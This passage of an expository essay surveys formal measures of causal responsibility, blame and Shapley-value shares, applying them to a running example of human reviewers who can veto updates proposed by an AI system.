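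This contingency is strange because Billy misses, although we assumed that he never does. Halpern and Pearl also considered a version of their definition in which the modeller can rule out unreasonable settings. If we rule out this setting, making Suzy's throw pivotal requires one change, stopping Billy from throwing, so her degree is 1/2 after all. Ruling out settings can never raise a degree, since it only removes ways of making a choice pivotal.

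Halpern makes the restriction systematic by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. The imagined world in which the outcome changes must be at least as normal as the actual one. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to add poison. The person would die only in a world with poison and no antidote. Poisoning is abnormal but the absence of an antidote is normal, so Halpern treats this world and the actual one as incomparable, and the antidote isn't a cause of survival. The last row of the table has the same structure. If the AI hardly ever proposes anything and vetoes are rare, the veto's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0.

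The ranking has a more troubling effect on an ordinary day when an update goes out. If normal means frequent, and the human vetoes only 3% of the time, a world with a veto is less normal than the actual one. We can't use that world to show that the release depends on the human, so the human's degree of responsibility for it falls from 1 to 0. People who rarely veto would therefore be less responsible for what they let through. We can avoid this by ranking worlds by duty instead. Halpern does this with a hospital where a hundred doctors all fail to treat a patient, and only the doctor assigned to the patient counts as a cause. Similarly, a reviewer whose job is to stop harmful updates has a degree of 1 if they let one pass.

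Halpern later changed the definition again. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the new version freezes other variables at their original values instead of considering contingencies. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because whether the bottle shatters depends on it once we freeze BH at 0. But no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause, since Mr B wins anyway if we freeze the other ten. Only a group of six votes is a cause, and if we give each vote one over the size of the group, we get 1/6 again. Suzy's degree is 1 if freezing a variable doesn't count towards k, and 1/2 if it does. Chockler keeps the older definition but takes k to be the size of the smallest suitable W, which counts every variable in it, changed or not. This gives Suzy 1/2 even if we rule out no settings.

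### Degree of blame

These degrees assume that we know all the facts. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × degree of responsibility in (M, u),

where the sum runs over every causal model M and context u that the agent considers possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who wrongly felt certain of having blanks could have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

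Degree of blame differs from blameworthiness, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define using δ, the change the agent expects to make in the probability of the outcome. A voter who knows that the other ten will all choose Mr B has a δ of 0 but a degree of blame of 1/6.

We can also calculate blame from what people know afterwards. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays a cornfield with insecticide, which raises Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the expected cost of the spraying, before anyone falls ill, is $30. Once Glenn has caught a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

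### Does the degree measure control?

A low degree of responsibility often indicates redundancy. Chockler describes a system that must grant every request and grants one of them three times. Each of those three grants has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system would still meet its specification if it lost any two. Engineers would usually welcome this redundancy. The degree of responsibility measures it well, but is less good at measuring how much control each party has.

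The degrees don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election, to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 2 when an update goes out. A degree of 1/2 isn't a half share, either. If Suzy's and Billy's stones hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each child has a degree of 1/2, but Chockler and Halpern note that under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

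Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables when some contributions are larger than others. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. Their weighted formula divides the weight of a person's variable by that weight plus the weights of the variables in W. Here W can be empty, so both people still get 1. The weights matter only if either load alone would have collapsed the porch. If it could bear only 99 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

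Another problem is that the degree describes one past event, while control is usually an ongoing ability. When an update goes out, the human has a degree of 1 whether they studied it for an hour or never look at updates. When the AI proposes nothing and the human doesn't veto, the human's degree is 0, even though they could have blocked anything it proposed.

We could try to fix this by averaging the degree over many days. With the earlier rates of 90% for proposals and 3% for vetoes, the human's average degree is 0.9015 and the AI's is 0.9715. Their total causal effects are 0.9 and 0.97. The extra 0.0015 comes from the 0.3% of days when the AI proposes nothing and the human vetoes anyway, when each has a degree of 1/2. So in this example the average is outcome sensitivity plus a small addition for these overdetermined days. Like the size of the total causal effect, the average ignores direction.

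### Dependence on the model

The degree also depends on which variables and values the modeller includes. Halpern discusses a case in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. Suppose the first defendant could only discharge 15 units or none. Then the second defendant isn't a cause, because 15 units cause the injury without the second defendant's discharge, and 13 units alone are too few. But if the first defendant could have discharged 4 units, the injury would in that case have depended on the second defendant's 13, so the second defendant has a degree of 1/2.

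Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage. When people disagree about causes, they often disagree about which model best represents the situation, and a formal definition makes that disagreement explicit. If a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, most people may blame the drinking, but a road engineer may look at the sharp bend and a politician at the legal drinking age. Each can learn something useful from a different model. For the effluent case, Halpern suggests choosing a model whose values reflect the options the defendant actually had. A defendant with an on–off switch had two options, while one who could adjust the flow had many. This is a good rule for measuring control, because control depends largely on what options a person has.

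Rankings of normality are harder to defend in this way. Halpern admits that a modeller could make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking. He replies that psychologists have learned a good deal about what people treat as normal, including what happens often, what morality requires and what convention prescribes. But as the veto example showed, ranking by frequency and ranking by duty can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

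Halpern also argues that the NESS test (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set), the main alternative in legal theory, depends on similar choices without making them explicit. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test from an idea of Hart and Honoré's. Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but wouldn't have been without that event. Each vote in the 11–0 election easily qualifies, since any six votes were sufficient and five wouldn't have been.

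Wright's test has more trouble when one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone isn't, so the test appears to count Claire's act as a cause. Wright replies that the sufficient set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the two events were just as sufficient without this condition, because Pamela would be dead either way. And if we add it, we might also have to add that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. Wright's test needs an account of sufficiency, which Halpern thinks would require something like structural equations.

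This is a good defence of the definition as an account of causation. It helps less when we compare the human's part in two AI systems, because the two degrees are comparable only if we made the same modelling choices for both.

### How people judge responsibility in groups

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow 1/(k + 1). They asked about responsibility and blame, which people may not equate with control, but the results show which features of a joint outcome matter to people.

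In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people each played a game in a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, everyone counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and the participant then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. The result depended on the sum of the players' errors for some participants, on the worst player for others, and on the best player for the rest. In one example under the worst-player rule, two players made errors large enough to lose the round. Neither could have saved the team alone, so the but-for test gives everyone 0, while 1/(k + 1), with k = 1, gives those two players 5 out of 10 each.

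The median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for 1/(k + 1), compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for a rule that matched responsibility to the size of each player's error. The formula fit best for 52 participants, and the error-matching rule for the other 17. However, the responsibility people assigned also varied with the size of the errors, whereas the formula took account only of success or failure.

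Judgments of responsibility also depend on what the people being judged know. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes an experiment with teams of three athletes who performed in turn and needed 15 points between them, with at most 10 points each. When the first two had already settled the result, participants gave the third less credit or blame, but only if the participants had learned that the athletes knew their teammates' scores. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not include such knowledge, which enters only into their degree of blame.

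Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested the formula more directly in *Finding fault*, using teams whose members had unequal roles. In one experiment, four players (A, B, C and D) each had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. The team won if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. Participants judged four cases in which A failed and the team lost.

| Who succeeded | Changes needed to make A pivotal | A's predicted degree | A's blame, compared with the first case |
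|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | – |
| B | 3 | 1/4 | Lower |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | Not significantly different |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | Higher |

The prediction of 1/4 relies on the original AC2(b). Under the stricter version that Halpern uses, A's failure isn't a cause when B succeeds, because changing only C and D would make the team win even though A failed. Its degree of responsibility would therefore be 0.

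Participants' judgements mostly moved in the predicted direction, but they differed from the formula in another case besides C's success. When everyone failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four players 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explained this by counting the ways in which each player could become pivotal. For A there is only one, in which C and D succeed and B fails. For D there are three, because C must succeed along with A, B or both.

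Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, proposed that people also consider how much the team needed each player before anyone acted. The team could win without A or without B, but not without C or D. They call this criticality, and they call closeness to making a difference, measured by 1/(k + 1), pivotality. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, give the formula

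criticality = [P(team succeeds | player succeeds) − P(team succeeds | player fails)] / P(team succeeds | player succeeds).

When two players each succeed half the time, each has a criticality of 1 if both must succeed and (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 if one success is enough. Each player's chance of being pivotal is one half in both cases, so that chance alone can't explain why people consider players more critical when the team needs both.

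In an experiment with 36 judgements per participant, people held a player more responsible when either pivotality or criticality rose and the other stayed the same. Criticality could outweigh pivotality. When both members of a pair failed, people held a player more responsible if the team had needed both to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula 1/(k + 1) predicts the reverse, giving 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Gerstenberg and Lagnado report that a weighted combination of the two measures correlated with people's judgements at 0.97, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. Lagnado and Gerstenberg say that the model explained 81% of the variance. A correlation of 0.97 implies 94%, so the two figures may come from different ways of averaging the data.

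We can also calculate criticality for the release example and, unlike 1/(k + 1), we can do so before anyone acts. If success means releasing an update, the AI's proposal and the human's consent each have a criticality of 1, because a release requires both. If success means not releasing a bad update, the criticality is (1 − 0.1)/1 = 0.9 for the human's veto and (1 − 0.03)/1 = 0.97 for the AI's restraint. These values equal their total causal effects.

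## Redundant human vetoes and overdetermined outcomes

Suppose that n people now review the AI's updates, and that any one of them can veto. The release equation becomes

R = P × (1 − V₁) × (1 − V₂) × … × (1 − Vₙ).

Suppose an AI proposes an update that goes out unless at least one of n reviewers vetoes it. If nobody vetoes it, each reviewer's choice is pivotal, because any one of them could have stopped the update, so each choice has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all n reviewers veto it, the update would have been blocked even if one of them had let it pass, so no veto is pivotal and the outcome is overdetermined. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other choices that must change to make a given choice pivotal. Here the other n − 1 vetoes would have to be withdrawn, so each veto has a degree of 1/n.

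Under a different rule, the reviewers can block an update only if they all veto it:

R = P × (1 − V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ).

This reverses the pattern. If all n veto, each veto is pivotal and has a degree of 1. If nobody vetoes, we would have to add n − 1 vetoes before the remaining reviewer's choice mattered, so each reviewer has a degree of 1/n for the release. The degrees for three reviewers are given below. Any reviewer not mentioned has a degree of 0.

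| Number of vetoes | If any veto blocks | If only a unanimous veto blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Released: 1 for each reviewer | Released: 1/3 for each reviewer |
| 1 | Blocked: 1 for the one who vetoed | Released: 1/2 for each who didn't veto |
| 2 | Blocked: 1/2 for each who vetoed | Released: 1 for the one who didn't veto |
| 3 | Blocked: 1/3 for each reviewer | Blocked: 1 for each reviewer |

When any one of three reviewers can block an update, each appears to have the maximum degree of responsibility, 1, if we look only at releases, but only 1/3 if we look only at unanimous vetoes. The reviewers have the same power in both cases, since any of them could have stopped any update. Human control in the same institution can therefore look strong or weak depending on which updates the reviewers happened to receive.

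Halpern mentions that a degree of 1/2ᵏ might sometimes fit our intuitions better than 1/(k + 1). That would make the asymmetry larger. With ten unanimous vetoes, each would have a degree of 1/512 instead of 1/10, while the degrees for a release would still be 1.

### More reviewers, less influence each

Before anyone has acted, the effect of one reviewer's veto depends on how often the other reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the AI proposes a flawed update, and each reviewer independently fails to veto 10% of such updates. With only one reviewer, a veto lowers the probability of release from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. With three reviewers, any of whom can block the update, one person's veto makes a difference only when both of the others miss the flaw, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. All three miss it with probability 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a single reviewer. Adding two reviewers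 therefore makes both each person's effect and the chance of releasing a flawed update a hundred times smaller.

Suppose instead that the reviewers have the same training and follow the same checklist, so they miss exactly the same flaws. Together they miss 10% of flawed updates, the same as one reviewer would. When we intervene on one reviewer's choice, the other two still veto 90% of flawed updates, so the effect of one veto is 0.1. Adding two identical reviewers therefore reduces the first reviewer's effect from 1 to 0.1 without improving safety.

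| Reviewers | Rule | Flawed updates released | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10% | 1 |
| Three, independent | Any veto blocks | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Three, identical | Any veto blocks | 10% | 0.1 |
| Three, independent | Only a unanimous veto blocks | 27.1% | 0.81 |
| Three, identical | Only a unanimous veto blocks | 10% | 0.9 |

If three independent reviewers must all veto an update to block it, each has 81 times as much influence as when one veto is enough, but 271 times as many flawed updates get through. Requiring all three vetoes has the advantage of blocking fewer sound updates. If each reviewer wrongly vetoes 3% of sound updates, the three block 8.7% of them when one veto is enough, but only about one in 37,000 when all three must veto.

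Real reviewers probably miss some of the same flaws, but not all of the same ones. Suppose that 5% of flawed updates have a flaw that no reviewer can see, and that each reviewer independently misses enough of the others to bring their total miss rate to 10%. Three reviewers together would then miss just over 5% of flawed updates, about fifty times the figure for fully independent reviewers, and a hundred reviewers would still miss 5%. Adding a second reviewer who looks at different evidence helps more than adding any number who look at the same evidence.

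We can't tell from reviewers' individual error rates how far they share blind spots. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If three such testers judged the same command independently, all three would let it through about 64% of the time. If the same features of the command misled all of them, the figure would be 86.4%. Fatigue may be one source of correlation, because testers refused less often as the session went on, and three people working through the same long queue may tire together. Three copies of one AI model, given the same update and the same instructions, would probably be close to the case where all three are misled together.

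Reviewers may also take less care because they know that others are checking. For three independent reviewers to do better than one who misses 10% of flaws, each must miss fewer than about 46%. Each can therefore be much less careful than the single reviewer, but only if their lapses don't coincide.

A reviewer's average degree of responsibility can also be a poor guide to their influence. With one reviewer, the average was almost the same as the total causal effect. With three independent reviewers, any of whom can block an update, each has an average degree of about 0.33 for the outcomes of flawed updates, but the effect of each reviewer's veto is only 0.01. Most of the average comes from updates that two or three reviewers vetoed. If the reviewers are identical, the average rises to 0.4, even though the group is a hundred times more likely to miss a flaw.

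### Credit without a deciding vote

The NESS test counts each necessary element of a sufficient set as a cause. Halpern objected that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines a set of events as sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the remaining variables take.

If any one veto can block a release and all n reviewers veto, a set containing just one of those vetoes is sufficient to prevent the release. Removing the veto leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing, so every veto is a cause. If the update is released instead, the sufficient set must contain the AI's proposal and all n decisions not to veto, so each of those decisions is also a cause. We get both results without having to imagine any other reviewer voting differently.

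Not everyone agrees that each of several redundant events is a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, only the n vetoes together are the cause. But Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use the NESS test in an account of who is responsible when many people act. The account requires that the person chose autonomously, that the choice was a causal factor in the outcome, and that the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They reply partly to Philip Pettit, who argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Pettit worried that people could exploit this by organising so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did together.

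Suppose an AI proposes a harmful update that will be released unless all three human reviewers veto it, and none of them does. One reviewer's veto would not have changed the outcome. But each reviewer's decision to let the update pass, together with the AI's proposal, was sufficient for the release, and the proposal alone wasn't. So each decision was a cause, and each reviewer could have avoided being a cause by vetoing. On Braham and van Hees's account, all three are responsible if vetoing was a reasonable option.

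That seems right as a judgement about the reviewers, but it is not much use for measuring control. The test's result is "yes" for both a lone reviewer and one of a hundred, and for both a voter in a 6–5 election and one in an 11–0 election. It therefore doesn't distinguish a reviewer who was the last safeguard from one who was redundant.

Beckers accepts the general approach but finds two faults in the details. One is that Braham and van Hees treat strategies as leading directly to the outcome, which is a problem when one cause preempts another. If the first reviewer's veto closes the ticket before the second reviewer's veto can take effect, both vetoes count as causes in their framework. Beckers traces the causal path through the intermediate variables, so only the first veto counts as a cause.

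The other fault concerns the opportunity to do otherwise, which in Beckers's reconstruction means that another action was less likely to cause the outcome. He imagines a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is already on. If he turns his on, the bomb is certain to explode, but because of the wiring his action counts as a cause only if the first switch is off, a 40% chance. Leaving his switch off has a 60% chance of counting as a cause. The condition therefore excuses him for making the explosion certain. Beckers concludes that people should first minimise the probability of the outcome, and only then the probability of causing it.

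He also proposes a graded version, which adds the two increases in probability and gives the second a weight α:

degree = increase in P(outcome) + α × increase in P(causing the outcome).

Both increases are relative to the best alternative and depend on the agent's own beliefs, and a negative second term counts as zero. A reviewer under the unanimity rule who lets a harmful update pass has a degree of responsibility of α if they were sure that the others would let it pass too, because the first term is then 0. If they were sure that the others would veto, the degree is 1 + α. So everyone who contributed bears some responsibility, as under the NESS test, and those who expected to make a difference bear more. Beckers leaves the value of α open.

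### When nobody is responsible, or everybody is

A responsibility void, or responsibility gap, is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Whether redundant vetoes create one depends on the definition of responsibility. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible if, at some point, the agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In their example, launching American Minuteman II missiles requires an order from the President and two officers who turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

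Three reviewers who decide simultaneously, any of whom can block, are in the same position. If the update goes out, the AI and all three reviewers are responsible. If all three veto it, none of them is responsible, since none could have guaranteed a release. Under the NESS test, each reviewer would count as a cause of the block. The same gap in responsibility arises when the reviewers block an urgent security fix, though it may seem harmless when they block a flawed update.

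Naumov and Tao prove that a decision procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point where one agent can settle the matter either way. In their example, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee either result, but the dean could have, and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A company could close the gap in the same way by giving one manager the power to decide before the reviewers do. Someone would then be responsible for every outcome, but that person might not have looked at the update.

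The opposite problem is that several agents are responsible for the same outcome and can blame each other. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study this problem for agents who act in turn and know what the others have done. They prove that two agents can avoid it only if one of them is a dictator, who can secure every possible outcome from the start. In the release example with a single reviewer, neither party can do that, and both are responsible when an update goes out. Changing the rules so that the AI and the human never share responsibility would require making one of them a dictator.

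### Axioms for individuals and groups

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, look for a number instead of a yes or no, and want it to apply to groups as well as individuals. They judge candidate measures by a list of axioms, properties that one might want such a measure to have. Two of these pull in opposite directions:

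- No responsibility voids: if nothing depends on chance or unknown circumstances, and a bad outcome was avoidable, at least one group bears some responsibility when it happens.
- No unavoidable backward responsibility: every group has a strategy from the start that guarantees it will bear no responsibility afterwards. ("Backward" means for what has already happened.)

Five measures of responsibility were tested. Strict causation assigns full responsibility to whoever took the step that made the bad outcome certain. The guaranteed-likelihood measure is how much a step raised the probability of the bad outcome, assuming everyone acts as well as possible from then on. The worst-case measure is how much the step raised the lowest probability of that outcome that the agent could still guarantee. For each thing the others might do, the risk measure compares the agent's action with the best one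 available, then takes the largest shortfall. The negligence measure is this risk minus the smallest risk the agent could have taken.

| Measure | No voids | No unavoidable responsibility | Larger groups never bear less | Full responsibility for a necessary act | Full responsibility for a lucky escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guaranteed likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
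| Worst case | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Shooting at a prisoner with a gun that turns out not to be loaded is an example of a lucky escape. Heitzig and Hiller write in their discussion that the worst-case and negligence measures always hold at least one group responsible, but their table lists "no" for both. The follow-up paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) confirms that the negligence measure does not always do so.

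Their example of two self-driving cars shows why. The cars approach each other on a two-lane road and pass safely only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. Neither knows what the other will do, so either move could lead to a crash. The risk measure gives each car full responsibility whatever it does, even if they pass safely. The negligence measure subtracts the unavoidable risk and gives both cars zero responsibility, even if they crash.

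Hiller and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can satisfy both axioms and a third, knowledge symmetry, which requires the same action to count equally in situations the agent can't tell apart. The car example makes this plausible. If a measure also treats the two lanes alike, each car's contribution is the same whichever way it moves. If that contribution is positive, the car can't avoid it, and if it is zero, no car is responsible for a crash.

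Strict causation and guaranteed likelihood satisfy both axioms only by violating knowledge symmetry. Suppose three reviewers vote by secret ballot and nobody vetoes a flawed update. Applying these measures requires putting the ballots in some order. If any single veto blocks the release, it becomes certain only with the last ballot, so the last reviewer bears full responsibility and the others bear none. If only a unanimous veto blocks it, the first ballot makes it certain, so the first reviewer bears full responsibility. But the reviewers didn't know the order, and it made no difference to what any of them could do.

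The worst-case measure has a different weakness. Under the unanimity rule, a single veto can't guarantee that the update is blocked, because another reviewer may let it pass. The measure therefore assigns zero responsibility to each reviewer, even one who released the update after the other two had vetoed it. Only all three reviewers as a group can bear any responsibility.

The risk and negligence measures do better here. Under both rules, they assign full responsibility to every reviewer who doesn't veto a flawed update, since a veto would have been safe and might have been decisive. This holds even if a colleague's veto blocks the update. The two reviewers as a pair then bear no responsibility, so a group can bear less than one of its members. The measures differ when a reviewer can't tell a flawed update from an urgent fix and has no probabilities to go on. Both choices are then equally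 risky, so the reviewer bears full responsibility under the risk measure and none under the negligence measure.

Heitzig and Hiller deliberately ignore how likely the other agents are to act one way or another, because they don't want people to escape responsibility by saying that everyone else would have let the update through. That is a reasonable position on blame, but it means their measures don't account for correlation between agents. A reviewer who lets a flawed update pass gets the same score whether their colleagues are independent or identical, and whether there is one colleague or ninety-nine.

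Responsibility is fractional under one of the voting rules they consider, in which everyone votes and a randomly drawn ballot decides. If three reviewers use this rule and all vote to pass a flawed update, each has a responsibility of 1/3 by every measure except strict causation, for a total of 1. But the group then misses 10% of flaws, the same as a single reviewer.

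## Dividing a joint outcome into shares

To say that a human holds 60% of the control over an outcome, we need shares that add up to 100%. The measures so far generally don't provide them. For example, when an update goes out, the AI's and the human's degrees of responsibility add up to 2. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe the same problem with payments. If a group earns 1 when everyone takes part and nothing otherwise, each member's contribution is 1, because the group would earn nothing without them. The group can't pay everyone 1, so it needs a rule for dividing its earnings.

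### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that has become the standard one. It starts from a function v that gives the value v(S) of every coalition S, with v = 0 for the empty coalition. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order. An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which the value rises when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

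φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain agent i. The agents can join in n! different orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of those orders, the agents who join before i are exactly the members of S.

A release requires both the AI and the human, so v = 1 if both take part and v = 0 otherwise. Whoever joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 1/2. Either party alone can prevent a release, so for prevention whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. The shares are again 1/2 each.

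*MACIE* (2025), which uses the Shapley value to explain how groups of AI agents behave, lists four properties of the rule:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that contributes nothing gets 0.
- Additivity: an agent's share in two games added together is the sum of its shares in each. For example, its share in two days' releases is its share in Monday's plus its share in Tuesday's.

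Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves this for a single game by applying the axioms only to combinations of that game's subgames. So we can use the Shapley value to divide control over one outcome without accepting the axioms for all games.

However, the axioms don't determine v. In *MACIE*, v(S) is the outcome when the members of S follow their learned policies and everyone else follows a baseline policy. The shares therefore depend on the baseline, as the total causal effect did. If the baseline is doing nothing, the AI and the human each get 1/2 under a sign-off rule, but under a veto rule the AI gets 1 and a human who lets the update pass is a null player and gets 0.

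### The hundred fishermen

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame in cases where a group is plainly to blame but its members are almost blameless individually. In their example, the fish in a lake die out if at least ten of a hundred fishermen overfish, and each fisherman expects at least ten others to do so.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blame for the group first. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by lobbying for a limit on catches or installing sensors to monitor them:

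group blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N.

Here δ is the amount by which coordination would have reduced the probability of the outcome, and N sets how much costs matter, as it does for individuals. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative it could have brought about. Modelling all the meetings and laws that might lead to an agreement would be extremely hard, so Friedenberg and Halpern assign a cost directly to each possible result. The group's blame doesn't depend on whether the fishermen would have wanted to coordinate, but if no two of them speak the same language, the cost is very high and the blame is close to 0.

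The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern replace the null player and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity. If a person adds more to every group's blame in one scenario than in another, strong monotonicity requires that person's share to be at least as large in the first. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

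Suppose three reviewers can block a harmful update only by a unanimous veto, and each is sure that the others will let it pass. Each reviewer alone has a δ of 0. As a group, they could have blocked the update with certainty by holding a two-hour meeting. With N = 10, the group's blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If no smaller group could have achieved anything, each reviewer's share is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

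If all hundred fishermen are alike, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame, which is at most 0.01. Each fisherman is therefore still almost blameless, but the shares now add up to the group's blame.

The division can be less obvious when people differ. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, so it fails. One of the five believed beforehand that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points by applying social pressure, at a cost of 100 each. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen from about 54% to almost 100%. After the discount for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390, of which her share is 0.073. The table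 shows how the figures change if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Making it easier for one member to change her vote doesn't affect the group's blame, because the seven members' best plan is to apply pressure and leave her vote unchanged. It does raise her share, because in some smaller groups her vote is worth changing. When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but her share rises slightly, since her vote matters more. Even a member who voted yes bears some blame, because she could have pressured the others.

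Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper's 1968 objection to dividing blame at all. He argued that some collective responsibility is like the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a specific amount of flavour in each. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency axiom. The objection also applies to control. A release needs both a proposal and consent, and the release equation doesn't assign half of it to each. The halves come from symmetry and the decision to make the total 1.

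The cost of coordination may be more useful for measuring control than the shares are. In the earlier example, two hours of paperwork reduced a reviewer's blame without reducing their control. But reviewers who can't contact each other can't choose to veto together, so a high cost of coordination does limit what they control as a group. To measure that limit, we would have to separate the cost of coordination from the ordinary costs of acting, because Friedenberg and Halpern include both in the same discount.

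### A collision between two cars

Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside a coalition S tries to prevent the outcome, so they don't have to choose a baseline. The coalition's members follow the strategies they actually used, and v(S) is the lowest probability of the outcome that the others could achieve. This turns a version of the NESS test, which gives only a yes or a no, into a numerical measure.

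In their snowy junction example, a car that brakes still fails to stop with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The cars crash if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes. The four values are as follows.

| Coalition | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | – | 1 |
| First car only | The second car brakes | 0.6 |
| Second car only | The first car brakes | 0.2 |
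| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

If the first car joins first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, a contribution of 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, a contribution of 0.8. Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The second car contributes 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its degree is 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars couldn't have avoided the remaining 12% risk even if both had braked.

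The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes are better. Braking would have stopped it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the second car, so it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. If the second car had perfect brakes, its degree of responsibility would rise to 0.6 and the first car's would fall to 0.4.

The degrees depend on what the cars did as well as on what they could do. If both brake and crash anyway, each has a degree of 0 for the crash, since neither could have made the crash less likely. If they brake and pass safely, their degrees for passing safely are 0.64 and 0.24, the same as their degrees for a crash they could have prevented. In the safe case, the outsiders try to cause a crash by not braking.

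In the release example, this method gives the AI and the human 1/2 each when an update goes out, under both the veto rule and the sign-off rule. That seems better than using inaction as the baseline. But the shares stay equal whatever the parties' habits. If the AI proposes an update on 90% of days and the human vetoes 3% of proposals, the probability of a release is 0.873 and each party's degree is half of that. The human's share of a release is also half if they veto half of all proposals or never look at them.

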